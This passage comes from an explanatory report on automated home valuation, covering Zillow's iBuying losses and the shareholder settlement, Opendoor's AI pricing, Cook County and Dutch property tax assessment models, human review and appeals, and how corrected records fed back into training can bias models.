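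Sales growth slowed in the price range where Zillow seemed to be most active, according to a Bank of America analysis reported in Kahn (2021), *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*. The number of sales was 48% higher than a year earlier at the peak in May, but later only about 3% higher. These figures measure the number of sales, so they do not show that prices fell.

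The same analysis covered more than 300 houses that Zillow was trying to sell. Zillow first listed them at an average of 5% above what it had paid, then cut the asking prices by about 6%. This fits the company's explanation fairly well, because managers who knew they were paying far too much would probably not have set the first asking prices even higher, although a seller loses little by starting high.

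But the size of the additions suggests that they caused much of the loss. If homes bought at the old offers had gone on earning 5.5%, paying 7% to 8% more for them would have turned that gain into a loss of about 2%. Kahn reports that Zillow expected to lose 5% to 7% across the houses it owned or had agreed to buy. The additions would then account for roughly two thirds of the fall from profit to loss, and slower price growth, delays and other causes for the rest. This estimate relies on one former employee's memory of the average addition, so the true share could be quite different.

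It is less clear whether the additions overrode the algorithm or forecast prices. The former analyst believed that they reflected where the machine-learning team thought prices would be in 60 to 90 days, but could not give a specific basis for this. If so, the additions came from a model, and the company and its critics are partly describing the same failure. The former data scientist recalled instead that Zillow left its algorithms alone and raised offers above what they produced, because it was willing to take more risk. On the day of the closure, the chief financial officer told analysts that Zillow had decided it needed to buy faster.

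Some addition was justified, because the first-quarter returns were evidence that the offers were too low. Deppner and colleagues' formula likewise corrects a known bias in appraisals. A first addition of about 4% would have brought the return close to Zillow's limit. The second round is harder to defend. A delay in its own results may have misled Zillow, because it must have bought many of the homes it sold in the second quarter before the additions began. The return for that quarter was 5.8%, which made the offers look as low as before.

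A correction for bias should also shrink when the bias does. The former data scientist thought that Project Ketchup had effectively ended by August, when Zillow knew it would reach its purchase target, but doubted that anyone had removed the additions. The former analyst saw them until November. Zillow's managers had a target number of houses to buy, much as an appraiser who knows the contract price has a figure to reach.

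### Repairs and the choice of sellers

Zillow first blamed a backlog of repairs. In one southeastern market, a former manager usually had about 300 homes under renovation. By June 2021 about 700 were waiting for work, and by September about 1,000. Zillow attributed the backlog to shortages of labour and supplies. The complaint alleges that Zillow had also cut contractors' pay by around 20%, and that many of them stopped taking its jobs.

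Each empty house cost about $225 a day, according to one employee. The $304 million write-down came to about $31,000 for each of the roughly 9,800 homes Zillow then owned, so holding costs alone would explain it only if the average home had stood empty for an extra four and a half months. The asking prices are stronger evidence against the backlog as the main cause. KeyBanc, an investment bank, found that 66% of Zillow's homes were on sale for less than it had paid, by 4.5% on average. These homes had already reached the market. The backlog may have delayed them until the market was weaker, and cheaper repairs may have made them less attractive, but the backlog was itself partly a result of buying so many houses so quickly.

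Another possible cause is adverse selection, which means sellers accept the offers that are too high and refuse the ones that are too low. Suppose ten houses are each worth $400,000, and Zillow offers $420,000 for five and $380,000 for the others. The average offer is right. But if four owners accept the high offer and one accepts the low one, Zillow pays an average of $412,000, which is 3% too much.

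If Zillow now adds 7% to every offer, even the low ones are above $400,000. All ten owners accept, and Zillow overpays by 7%. Because Zillow buys every house, there is no longer any selection among these owners, but it loses more money. An acceptance rate of 74% therefore points more to offers that were generally too high than to clever sellers. Selection could still have affected who asked for an offer, since owners who know of a problem that isn't in the record have a good reason to try an iBuyer.

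Zillow's accuracy test missed this. In February 2021, its chief analytics officer said that homes whose owners had turned down an offer were selling, on average, for within 1% of it. An average error that small can hide large errors in both directions. The test also left out accepted offers, the only ones that cost Zillow money.

Zillow's purchase records could separate these explanations:

| Main cause | What the records would show |
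|---|---|
| Unpredictable prices | Losses even on houses bought without an addition, mostly where price growth slowed |
| Automatic additions | Larger losses where the addition was larger, and resale prices close to the analysts' own values |
| Repair backlog | Larger losses on houses that waited longer, and small ones on houses that needed no work |
| Adverse selection | Analysts' values too high for accepted offers but not for refused ones |

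The additions applied to only some offers until late summer, so the records allow a comparison of houses with and without them in the same cities and months. The comparison would be imperfect because Zillow did not assign the additions at random. The number of purchases is much weaker evidence. Zillow launched a new version of the Zestimate in June 2021. It gave its improved pricing models much of the credit for that spring's record purchases, while the shareholders credit the additions.

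On the available evidence, the additions were probably the largest single cause. If the complaint is accurate, neither the algorithm nor the experts set the prices that sellers accepted that summer. The Real Deal describes how estate agents and rival buyers nevertheless treated the closure as a victory for local expertise over a faulty algorithm.

### How the lawsuit ended

Shareholders sued two weeks after the closure. They alleged that Zillow had attributed purchases to better models and strong demand when it had won them by paying too much. According to Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al*, a judge let the claims proceed in December 2022, allowed a class action in August 2024 and later scheduled a trial for September 2027. An appeals court upheld the class action in 2025, and in October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal.

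About three weeks later, on 28 October, Zillow announced that it would pay $212.5 million in cash to settle (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). Insurance was to cover about $48 million. Zillow did not admit wrongdoing, and the settlement still needed a judge's approval. The shareholders' law firm, Hagens Berman (2026), believes it is the largest securities settlement in that federal district.

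The settlement does not show why the houses lost money. The case was about whether Zillow had misled its investors, and a company can price houses badly while describing its methods honestly. A trial might have made the purchase records public.

### Opendoor hands pricing to machines

Opendoor stayed in the business. In 2021 it employed property professionals on its pricing teams, but by 2025 it had the opposite problem to Zillow's. It was making low offers and buying few homes, 1,169 in the third quarter of 2025 compared with 3,504 a year earlier (RISMedia, 2025). A company that makes low offers can still overpay, because the owners who accept them may be the ones whose houses the model has overvalued.

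Opendoor's new chief executive, Kasra Nejatian, told investors on the *OPEN Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that the company believed "machines are better at pricing assets than humans". Opendoor had started using AI to assess homes, decide what to pay and process the purchase. This reduced the number of employees handling a contract from as many as 11 to one, according to Barchart's *OPEN Q3 Deep Dive*.

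The first results looked good. In the first quarter of 2026, Opendoor signed more than 5,000 purchase contracts, twice as many as in the previous quarter, and bought 2,474 homes. MarketBeat's *Opendoor Technologies Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) also shows that the share of its homes it had held for a long time fell from 51% to 10% in two quarters. Its margin on homes sold had improved every month since September 2025, according to Opendoor's *Q1 2026 Open House* (2026). In February, Nejatian had argued that one might expect such rapid expansion to cause "sloppy underwriting", but that the company had seen the opposite (RISMedia's *Opendoor Positive on Achieving Goals Despite Mixed Earnings Report* (2026)).

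It was too early to tell. When a company buys many more homes, the share it has held for a long time falls even if none of those sell. Margins also look best at the start, because the homes that sell first tend to be the ones it did not overpay for.

The third quarter of 2026 was much worse. Opendoor bought 4,865 homes but sold only 2,728, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Q3 2026* (2026). Its inventory of homes grew to $2.57 billion, and the share on the market for more than 120 days rose from 9% to 18% in one quarter. Gross margin fell to 3.7%, from 7.2% a year earlier, partly because Opendoor wrote down its homes by $53 million. Management conceded that it was behind on its goal of reaching a profit by the end of the year.

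Opendoor's write-down was about 2% of the value of the homes it held. Zillow's, at $31,000 per home, was closer to 8%, if its homes were worth the roughly $400,000 each that it was reportedly asking from investors. Nothing in the published results suggests that Opendoor raised its offers to meet a target.

Some of the trouble came from the market. Offerpad, a smaller iBuyer, also missed its revenue forecast for the quarter, taking in $78.1 million rather than $90 million to $100 million. Johansen (2026), in *What Offerpad Solutions (OPAD) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, attributes this to a rapid rise in mortgage rates late in the quarter, which slowed sales and led Offerpad to buy fewer homes. But the rise can explain only part of Opendoor's unsold stock, because homes that had been listed for more than 120 days at the end of September went on sale by early June and had already gone months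 without a buyer when rates rose.

These results also cannot show whether the machines price houses better than Opendoor's staff did, because the company changed its offers, its staffing and the number of homes it bought at about the same time. It also expanded Cash Now, More Later, an arrangement that puts less of its own money at risk on each home, according to Opendoor (2026). To judge the pricing, an outsider would need the machine's original value for each house and the eventual sale price, which will probably come last for the houses that Opendoor overvalued most.

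## Property tax assessments in Cook County and the Netherlands

A tax assessor has to value every home, including those that have not sold for decades. In Illinois, school districts and other local bodies decide how much money to raise, and owners pay most of that sum in proportion to their assessed values. An error on one home therefore changes its neighbours' bills, and when one owner wins a lower value, the others pay more. An assessment can match the market price and still be unfair if the assessor has valued other homes below their market prices.

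Cook County, which includes Chicago, has nearly 1.9 million parcels. Its assessor publishes the code for the model that values most homes, along with the rules for the staff who review the results.

### The model and what it cannot see

The Cook County Assessor's Office publishes its model's code and documentation in *model-res-avm* (2023), which now covers the 2026 version. The office trains the model on about 400,000 sales from the nine years before the assessment date, with roughly 100 features for each sale. Only about 25 of these features describe the individual property, while others include school districts, flood risk and distance to public transport. The office uses a separate model for condominiums.

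Until 2018, the office used a separate linear regression for each township. Since 2021 it has used one boosted-tree model for the whole county, built with Microsoft's LightGBM software. The office tried several other methods and found LightGBM consistently more accurate, though it concedes that a linear model is easier to explain. To test a new version, it leaves the most recent 10% of sales out of the training data and predicts their prices. It then retrains the model on every sale and estimates what each home would have sold for on 1 January of the assessment year.

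The model has very little data on the state of a house. The office records condition, but more than 98% of homes have the same rating, so the feature is useless for prediction. Staff can see buildings only from the outside. The model does not use photographs and has no data on kitchens, recent remodelling, pools or views. The office gives the example of a run-down mansion with many bedrooms in a good location, which the model may value far too highly. Anyone who has been inside a house can add a lot of information that the model lacks.

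The Cook County Assessor's Office calculates SHAP values for every home. It also looks for comparable sales by finding homes that the model's trees sort into the same final groups. Unlike an appraiser, it does not adjust the prices of these sales for differences between the homes. Since September 2025, owners have been able to use an online tool to look up the five comparable sales and the features that most affected their home's value. In *Does Location Really Matter?* (2025), which announced the tool, the office concedes that the published code was of little use to people without training in data science. It gives no evidence that owners find more errors with the new tool.

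### What staff may change

After the model has run, analysts look for values that seem wrong. *Desk Review*, from the Cook County Assessor's Office, tells them to pick out homes whose value is far from a recent sale price, has changed sharply since the previous year, or does not fit with the values of similar homes nearby. For each one, the analyst checks the deed, older records, aerial photographs and public street images.

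If the images contradict the record, the analyst decides which facts are right and a senior data scientist uses the model to recalculate the value. The analyst corrects the model's inputs but doesn't decide how much a feature such as a bathroom adds to the value. Overriding the model's value requires more authority. The senior data scientist can set a new value after judging that the software made an error, or when the assessor or another senior official authorises a change. Whoever makes a change must record a comment.

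Analysts may not change a model's value only because it is far from the sale price. Without this rule, they could move each value to match the latest sale, a practice known as sales chasing. The assessments would then look excellent in any test against sale prices, even though the errors for unsold homes would remain.

The rule does not remove the problem entirely. Analysts can compare a home's valuation with its sale price only if it has sold, so they have an extra reason to search the records of sold homes for mistakes. Even if every correction is accurate, the valuations of sold homes will improve more than those of unsold homes. Analysts have no reason to check an unsold home that has been valued slightly too low for years because its records omit a bathroom.

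For 2026, the office also greatly expanded its analysts' review of the sales used to train the model. Their decisions now override the algorithm that screens out suspect sales, such as a discounted sale to a relative.

The office does not appear to have published a comparison of values before and after desk review, but it did plan a good test. *Desk Review QA*, a task on one of its code sites, describes replacing the values of 100 random homes with wrong ones, half of them 10% to 40% too low and half 10% to 40% too high. The office would then count how many of the errors the analysts caught, and restore the original values before mailing any notices. No result seems to be public.

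The test would show how often analysts catch wrong values, but not how often they change good ones. Some planted errors would also be hard to spot. Residential values in Chicago rose by 18% in the 2024 reassessment, so a typical home given a value 15% too low would have looked almost unchanged from its previous assessment.

An outsider could measure the effect of desk review without the office's help, because the model's code, its input data and the values on the notices are all public. They could rerun the model, find the homes where its value differs from the one on the notice, and check which value was closer to a later sale price.

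### Measuring fairness between cheap and dear homes

Assessors judge their work by the sales ratio, which is a home's estimated market value divided by its sale price. The value-weighted ratio is the total of the estimated values divided by the total of the sale prices, so expensive homes count for more in it. The price-related differential (PRD) is the average sales ratio divided by the value-weighted ratio. If expensive homes have lower sales ratios than cheaper ones, the value-weighted ratio falls below the average and the PRD rises above 1, and assessors call the assessments regressive.

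Take three homes, and suppose that the owner of the most expensive one appeals and wins a 10% cut:

| Sale price | Estimated value | Ratio | Value after the appeal | Ratio after the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $110,000 | 1.10 | $110,000 | 1.10 |
| $300,000 | $300,000 | 1.00 | $300,000 | 1.00 |
| $1,000,000 | $900,000 | 0.90 | $810,000 | 0.81 |
| Average ratio | | 1.00 | | 0.97 |
| Value-weighted ratio | | 0.936 | | 0.871 |
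| PRD | | 1.07 | | 1.11 |

If the three owners have to pay $28,000 in total, the fair share for the owner of the cheapest home is $2,000. That owner pays $2,351 before the appeal and $2,525 after it. The owner of the middle home, which was valued correctly both before and after, pays $473 more because of the appeal, and the owner of the most expensive home pays $646 less. If the owner of the cheapest home had appealed instead and had its value corrected to $100,000, the PRD would have fallen to 1.04.

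The other common measure is the coefficient of dispersion (COD), the average distance of the ratios from their median, as a percentage of the median. It rises from 6.7 to 9.7 in the example. *Sales Ratio Studies*, from the Cook County Assessor's Office, accepts a COD between 5 and 15 and a PRD between 0.98 and 1.03, so these three homes would be within the COD range but outside the PRD range both times.

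A PRD slightly above 1 can arise by chance. If an assessor values two identical houses at $300,000 each, and one sells for $270,000 and the other for $330,000, their PRD is 1.01. The house that sold for less counts as a cheap home with a high ratio, although the assessor treated both houses alike. This is probably why the accepted range extends further above 1 than below it.

### Results for Chicago

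The Cook County Assessor's Office's *Chicago Reassessment Report 2024* (2025) compares the new values of single-family homes with 10,527 sales from 2023. The median ratio was between 0.95 and 0.98 in all eight city townships. The COD ranged from 4.3 to 33.6 and was above 15 in three townships, while the PRD ranged from 1.00 to 1.13 and was above 1.03 in three. The values met the standards comfortably in most of the city but missed them by a wide margin elsewhere.

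Even these figures probably make the assessments look better than they are. The office trained its final model on sales up to December 2023, including sales from the year used to test it. The office's rules also exclude the highest and lowest 5% of ratios from the calculation.

Independent research nevertheless supports the claim that assessments have become fairer. Christopher Berry of the University of Chicago studied home assessments under the current assessor, Fritz Kaegi, who took office in December 2018. According to the Cook County Assessor's Office's *Cook County Homeowners Saved $1.9 Billion Under Fritz Kaegi's Reforms* (2025), Berry found that owners of the cheapest 70% of homes have paid $1.9 billion less in tax than they would have under the previous system. Every price group is now within 10% of its correct share. The Real Deal's *Chicago tax assessor credited with some fixes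 to unfair system* (2025) adds that homes are under-assessed compared with sale prices, which affects how tax is divided between homeowners and businesses more than how it is divided among homeowners.

Berry's study compares two administrations. The office changed its model, data and managers over the same period, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the staff.

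### Owners choose the cases

An appeal also lets people correct the model's value, but only if the owner files one. Owners can appeal first to the assessor and then to the Board of Review, a separate body of three elected commissioners that charges no filing fee. Further appeals to a state board or the courts can take years.

Cook County has long relied on appeals. Consultants from the International Association of Assessing Officers quote a member of the assessor's staff who called the system Kaegi inherited "assessment by appeal". The better model has not reduced the number of appeals. The Cook County Board of Review (2026) decided the values of 578,057 parcels for tax year 2024, and owners appealed the assessments of nearly 45% of the parcels in Chicago.

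*A Broken Property Tax Appeals System* (Cook County Treasurer's Office, 2025) analysed more than two million appeals from 2021 to 2023. The table groups homes by the median household income of their neighbourhood. The last column shows how much higher tax bills were than they would have been if nobody had appealed.

| Neighbourhood income | Homes appealed | Appeals won | Cut in total home value | Rise in tax bills |
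|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 11.0% | 38.2% | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| $50,000 to $74,999 | 19.4% | 35.7% | 1.2% | 8.0% |
| $75,000 to $99,999 | 25.5% | 37.8% | 1.4% | 7.5% |
| $100,000 to $149,999 | 35.3% | 40.1% | 2.4% | 6.4% |
| $150,000 or more | 45.7% | 43.6% | 3.3% | 5.2% |

Bills rose even in the richest neighbourhoods because businesses won about 90% of the total reduction in assessed value. Owners of business property appealed 64% of the time, compared with 27% for homeowners, and many did so every year.

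The differences between neighbourhoods come mostly from how often owners appeal. Owners in majority-white neighbourhoods appealed 35.5% of their assessments, compared with 14.1% in majority-Latino neighbourhoods and 10.9% in majority-Black ones. A gap remained between neighbourhoods with similar incomes. But in reassessment years, appeals reduced the assessed values of the homes involved by similar proportions: 7.0% in white neighbourhoods, 6.7% in Latino ones and 7.5% in Black ones.

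Some of the gap has benign causes. Condominium associations often appeal for a whole building at once, and most condominiums are in white neighbourhoods. The Treasurer's Office also notes that Chicago's 2021 reassessment lowered initial values for many owners in poorer areas, which gave them less reason to appeal.

Appeals still affect fairness considerably. In that reassessment, they reduced assessed home values by 2.1% in Chicago's poorest neighbourhoods and by 6.9% in its richest. If the assessor's values had been perfectly even before appeals, the reductions would have left homes in the poorest neighbourhoods assessed about 5% higher, relative to market value, than homes in the richest. That would undo part of the improvement from a fairer model. If the assessor had instead overvalued homes in rich neighbourhoods, the same reductions would have made the values more even.

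### Whether the cuts were right

Appeals could make valuations more accurate, because owners know the interior condition of their homes and those with overvalued homes have the most to gain. Suppose there are ten homes worth $300,000 each, and the model values five at $330,000 and five at $270,000. If the owners of the overvalued homes appeal and get their valuations corrected, the average error drops from 10% to 5%. But the owners of the undervalued homes have little to lose by appealing too. If they also get $30,000 reductions, their homes are valued at $240,000, the average error returns to 10%, and half of the owners pay much less than their share of the tax.

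Telling which of these happens requires comparing values before and after appeals with sale prices. The Treasurer's study of homes measured appeals and tax bills instead. For commercial property, the county paid consultants to make the comparison, using more than 1,000 sales from 2020 to 2022. According to the Cook County Treasurer's Office summary of their report, the assessor had valued Chicago's businesses too highly overall, and the Board's cuts brought them to about the right level. In the southern suburbs, the assessor's values were about right and the Board cut them too far. In the northern suburbs, the assessor's values were already too low, and the Board reduced them further.

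Neither appeals to the assessor nor appeals to the Board made commercial values more uniform. This is the most informative result about human review, because correcting real errors should bring the ratios of assessed value to sale price closer together. The Board seems to have lowered values in general, which made them more accurate where they had been too high and less accurate elsewhere.

The evidence that owners submit may be part of the reason. The Cook County Assessor's Office's *Sales Ratio Analysis of Appraisals in Commercial Appeals* compared 60 appraisals with what the buildings later sold for. The median appraisal was 62% of the sale price. American mortgage appraisers, whose clients want a sale to go through, tend to value property at or above the contract price. An owner appealing a tax assessment wants a low figure and has no reason to submit an appraisal that came out high.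 The assessor is a party to these disputes and 60 is a small sample, but the gap is too large for ordinary disagreement between valuers to explain.

The Board rejects the charge that it shifts the tax burden, and argues that it corrects the assessor's mistakes. Its main example is a dispute over how to estimate a building's value from its income. A valuer can divide the yearly income by a capitalisation rate, the return that an investor expects. With an income of $81,000 and a rate of 10%, the building is worth $810,000. The Board adds the property tax rate, here 5.29%, to the 10%, which reduces the value to $529,758. The county's consultants recommended adding the tax rate. This is correct if the $81,000 is income before property tax, but it counts the tax twice if the owner has already deducted it. The assessor also wants both offices to agree on one method. Until they do, an owner can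 get a building's valuation cut by about a third by appealing to the Board, even if the assessor made no factual error.

For tax year 2024, the Board cut Chicago's commercial values by 17% and its residential values by about 1%. Homeowners' share of the city's tax base would have fallen from 51% to 49% under the assessor's values, but it rose to 54% after the Board's decisions. The Cook County Assessor's Office says the Board changed the county's tax base by 6.3% that year, compared with a median of 0.1% for boards in the rest of Illinois.

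The Cook County Assessor's Office has begun to argue against some appeals. In the 2025 reassessment of the northern suburbs, its staff contested reductions for 14 properties. Four received no cut, and another four received cuts of less than 25%, according to the office's *North Suburban Homeowners See Slower Burden Shift in 2025 Reassessment*. The office's arguments seem to have made a difference, though it presumably chose cases it expected to win.

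Appeals are least likely to correct the model's mistakes where few people file them. *Brace For Impact* (Quig and Nitkin, 2025) reports that assessments doubled in 2024 for 37,000 homes on Chicago's South and West Sides, partly because investors had been buying there. Many of the increases may be right. In West Englewood, for example, the median price of a single-family home rose from $65,000 in 2020 to $143,000 in 2024. But the model cannot distinguish a renovated house from a neglected one, so a few expensive renovations could raise the assessments of nearby homes whose kitchens have not been replaced in 40 years. The owners of those homes could appeal to correct the error, but only 3.4% of West Englewood's homeowners appealed in 2021.

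### The right to check a value in the Netherlands

Dutch municipalities revalue every property each year under a law known as the WOZ, largely using models. In August 2018, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that when an authority reaches a decision wholly or partly through an automated process, it must make the choices, data and assumptions behind that process clear enough for the person affected to check and dispute them. Otherwise the owner faces a "black box" and cannot argue with the authority on equal terms.

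Dutch homeowners can get a valuation report that lists the recorded facts about their home and the sale prices of similar homes, and they can ask for other data behind the value. The ruling concerns what an individual owner can check, so a government probably could not satisfy it by handing over thousands of lines of code. Cook County publishes its code, but that does not give owners the same help in checking their own valuations.

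The right has been hard to put into practice. Five years after the ruling, Kastelein (2023), in *Van black box naar glass box* ("From black box to glass box"), was still looking for ways to make the models' values easier to understand. Some owners complain that not all municipalities provide a useful comparison report.

Disclosing assumptions also helps only if there is evidence for them. For buildings that rarely sell, Dutch valuers start from the cost of a replacement and subtract an amount for age, which depends on what they assume the building will be worth at the end of its life. A building that would cost €1 million to replace and is halfway through its expected life is worth €600,000 today if its final value is 20% of the replacement cost, and €500,000 if its final value is zero. An owner who receives the 20% figure can see that it matters but cannot show that it is wrong. In Parket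 bij de Hoge Raad's *ECLI:NL:PHR:2023:1012* (2023), an adviser to the Supreme Court suggested that policymakers look for a verifiable way to derive the final value from market data. If they could not find one, the adviser thought it might be time to set the value to zero.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made by automated means alone, which gives authorities a separate reason to involve a person. Jak (2018), in *Een black box voor een black box?*, asks what this means for government decisions. An authority could have an official approve each value, which might meet the legal requirement without making any value more accurate.

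*Staat van de WOZ in 2018* (2018), a letter from the Waarderingskamer, which supervises Dutch valuations, put the objection rate at 1.5% overall, about the same as the year before, and at 3.8% for properties other than homes. The rate for homes in Cook County between 2021 and 2023 was about 18 times the overall Dutch rate. Dutch owners have less to gain from objecting because their property tax is much lower, and the Dutch rate may have changed a good deal since 2018. An objection rate also does not show how many values were wrong, as West Englewood's low rate suggests, so the difference does not establish that Dutch values are that much better.

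The Dutch system has another check that does not depend on owners. Municipalities send data twice a year to the Waarderingskamer, which points out possible errors and inconsistencies for them to investigate (*Jaarverslag 2018*). A query from the supervisor can raise a value as easily as lower it, whereas an owner has an incentive not to report a second bathroom that is missing from the record.

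## What happens when corrections become training data

A lender that finds a bathroom missing from a house's record can correct the valuation of that house and use the corrected record to train the next model. The second use is less certain to help than the first, and more accurate training data can sometimes make valuations worse.

### How wrong records shrink a feature's price

Suppose a regression model uses only floor area, and each extra square foot really adds $150 to the price. The true areas average 1,600 square feet, with a standard deviation of 500. The recorded areas contain random errors with a tenth of the variance of the true areas, or a standard deviation of about 158 square feet.

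A regression on these records will not find the $150. Some of the homes with the largest recorded areas are in that group only because someone overstated their size, and they sold for what smaller homes sell for. The coefficient shrinks to

true coefficient × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true areas and E is the variance of the errors. Here the fraction is 1/1.1, or about 91%, so the model adds only $136 per square foot.

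Suppose a reviewer finds that a house recorded as 1,800 square feet really has 2,200. The house is worth $90,000 more than the average home, but the model valued it at only $27,000 more. Once the reviewer corrects the area, the same model values it at $82,000 more than average. The remaining $8,000 error will disappear only when the lender retrains the model on accurate records.

The table shows the standard deviation of the valuation errors that wrong areas cause in this example, depending on which records the lender has cleaned.

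| Records used to train the model | Records of the homes it values | Error caused by wrong areas |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | Uncorrected | $22,600 |
| Uncorrected | Corrected | $6,800 |
| Corrected | Corrected | $0 |
| Corrected | Uncorrected | $23,700 |

Most of the gain comes from correcting the home under review, and retraining adds the rest. The last row shows the risk of cleaning only the training data. A smaller coefficient is appropriate when records are unreliable, so a model trained on accurate records will give too much weight to the inaccurate ones that remain. Cook County's analysts have an extra reason to check homes that have sold, and the model is trained on those same homes.

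*Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* reports the same pattern in simulated medical models. When the new measurements were more precise than those in the training data, the models got better at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones, but their predictions were too close to the average. When the new measurements were less precise, the models got worse at this and their predictions were too extreme. The simulated errors were much larger than those in the floor-area example.

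The shrinkage can be worse when the model uses several features. If the other features predict half of the variation in floor area, the same errors reduce its coefficient to 83% of the true figure. The model then attributes some of the effect of size to the bathroom count, because larger homes have more bathrooms. As a result, correcting a floor area changes the valuation too little, while correcting a bathroom count can change it too much.

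This all assumes that errors are random, but many real errors understate a house's size because records miss extensions. Slides from the North Carolina Department of Revenue show one house whose record left out a two-storey section and another that had been missing from the records since 2014. In 77% of the 65 counties that answered a survey, at least 11 years had passed since anyone last measured the properties. If every record understates floor area by a tenth, correcting only one will lead to that house being overvalued, as in the earlier example of a neighbourhood whose records all leave out second bathrooms.

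### Corrected facts and corrected values

When a reviewer corrects a house's record to show a second bathroom and the house later sells, the lender can train the next model on the correct number of bathrooms and the sale price. Neither depends on the reviewer's opinion of the house's value. But if the reviewer replaces the model's valuation with $410,000, that figure is an opinion, and a model trained on it learns to imitate the reviewer.

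The lenders' appraisers in Eriksen and colleagues' study valued foreclosed homes 4% above the contract price on average. A model trained on such values would learn to do the same, and testing it against other appraisals would not reveal the problem. Lenders may still want to train on reviewers' values because every reviewed house has one, whereas many of the houses will not sell for years.

Anchoring complicates this further. Suppose the model's values are 6% too low and reviewers working alone would be 4% too high. They see the model's figure first and move two thirds of the way toward it, so their values come out 2.7% too low. The lender trains a new model on those values, shows its figures to the reviewers, and repeats the process:

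| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Original | −6.0% |
| After one round | −2.7% |
| After two rounds | −0.4% |
| After three rounds | +1.0% |
| After four rounds | +2.0% |
| Eventually | +4.0% |

The model improves for two rounds, then overshoots and drifts toward the reviewers' own bias because no sale prices enter the process. There seems to be no published study of an automated valuation model retrained on its reviewers' values, so the speed of this drift in practice is unknown.

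A lender can still use reviewers' values as an input to a model trained on sale prices, as Cao and colleagues did with analysts' forecasts.

Experts can also correct a model's explanation. *Talking Back* (2025), an overview of ways people can give feedback to AI systems, includes the case of an expert who agrees with the output but not with the reason for it. A property reviewer might accept a value of $375,000 but object that the deduction for a missing bathroom is too large. A visit to the house can't settle that objection, because it is an opinion about prices. Training on it carries the same risk as training on reviewers' valuations.

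Even a true fact can make the next model less accurate if the lender attaches it to the wrong sale. Suppose a house sold in 2019 with one bathroom, and the owner added a second in 2024. If the lender adds the second bathroom to the 2019 sale as well as the current record, the model will learn to undervalue second bathrooms. The lender therefore needs to record when each fact became true, as well as when someone reported it.

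Sale prices need checking too. *Hidden Errors in Big Data* (Smith, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) compared Cook County's records of single-family home sales from 2018 to 2021 with the versions sold by two data companies, ATTOM and Cotality. For 1% to 2% of the matched sales, the company's price was off by more than 5%. More than half of ATTOM's wrong prices were about two thirds of the true price. Smith and colleagues think the companies worked backward from the tax paid on the sale and either used the wrong town's rate or confused the buyer's share with the seller's.

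A reviewer who inspects the house will not find this kind of error. Comparing the two companies' data often won't reveal it either, because more often than not both had the same wrong price. If these errors cluster in particular towns, a model trained on the data would undervalue homes there.

### Corrections that favour the person who reports them

An owner who pays property tax gains by reporting that the record lists a bathroom the house doesn't have, and loses by reporting that it omits one. An owner about to sell has the opposite incentive.

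Suppose a tax district has 1,000 homes. Half have one bathroom and sell for $350,000, and half have two and sell for $375,000. In each half, 50 records list the wrong number of bathrooms. Homes listed with one bathroom then sell for $352,500 on average, because a tenth of them actually have two, and homes listed with two sell for $372,500 on average. A model trained on these records would estimate that a second bathroom adds $20,000 instead of $25,000.

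Now the 50 owners whose records list an extra bathroom report the mistake, the 50 whose records omit one don't, and the assessor retrains the model. The table shows how far the retrained model's values are from the sale prices.

| Homes | Before the corrections | After the corrections and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 450 with one bathroom, listed correctly | +$2,500 | +$2,273 |
| 50 with one bathroom, first listed with two | +$22,500 | +$2,273 |
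| 450 with two bathrooms, listed correctly | −$2,500 | $0 |
| 50 with two bathrooms, listed with one | −$22,500 | −$22,727 |

The corrections halve the average error, from $4,500 to $2,273, so they pass any ordinary test of accuracy. But the model now overvalues every home that really has one bathroom, and the only homes it undervalues belong to owners who kept quiet. As a result, the owners of the one-bathroom homes pay part of the tax that the owners who kept quiet should be paying.

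One-sided reports also mislead the assessor about the records. All 50 reports were about an extra bathroom in the records, so an office that relied on them would conclude that its records never leave a bathroom out. An inspector who visited 100 of the 1,000 homes at random would find about five unlisted bathrooms, though by chance it could easily be two or eight. The office would then know roughly how many errors remained and in which direction, and could send inspectors to more of the homes listed with one bathroom.

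The inspector should not see the existing record first, because someone who expects one bathroom may stop looking after finding it. The International Association of Assessing Officers (IAAO) calls this blind sampling in its *Standard on Data Quality* (2021). It also warns that assessments can score well in the usual tests even when the underlying data are poor, as they do here.

There seems to be no published measurement of how one-sided owners' corrections are. Tax appeals suggest the problem could be large, since an owner has no reason to appeal a value that is too low.

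### When the estimate influences the price

Sale prices are good training data partly because the model does not set them. But when a website publishes its estimates, it may create a feedback loop in which a high estimate raises the sale price and that price then helps train later estimates.

Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, measured this feedback loop for Zillow's Zestimate. They collected data roughly every two weeks on about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh from March 2019 to March 2021. A good kitchen can raise both a home's estimate and its price, so comparing the two would not show whether one affected the other. They therefore used three dates in 2019 when Zillow changed its algorithm, which abruptly moved the estimates for most homes even though the homes hadn't changed.

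When the estimate before listing was 1% higher, sellers asked for 0.733% more. Among homes with the same asking price, a 1% higher estimate after listing raised the sale price by 0.081%. The second figure is less certain because it comes from only 1,059 sales and relies on two of the three algorithm changes. Without one of those two, it falls to 0.054%, which is not statistically significant.

The estimate also responds to the market. Inman describes a home in California with an asking price of $380,000 and a Zestimate of $380,414. When a buyer agreed to pay $335,000, the Zestimate dropped to $346,364. At the time, Zillow said estimates usually changed after a listing because the listing supplied new facts about the home. Zillow began using the asking price directly in June 2019, according to its *Introducing a new and improved Zestimate algorithm*.

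Fu and colleagues calculated that Zillow's estimate rises by 0.565% in response to a 1% higher asking price. That figure is probably too high, because in the same analysis a 1% higher asking price went with a 0.539% higher estimate even for homes whose estimates they had collected the day before listing, when Zillow could not yet have had the asking price.

They then put these figures into a simulation of 10,000 similar homes and raised all the estimates in one week by an average of 20%. Asking prices jumped and sale prices rose a little, but both returned to normal after about 60 weeks. The disturbance faded mainly because each response is less than one-for-one. It also helped that each estimate draws on the prices of many homes, so random errors in individual prices tend to cancel out.

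The table follows an estimate that is $20,000 too high through one sale.

| Step | Error |
|---|---|
| Estimate before listing | +$20,000 |
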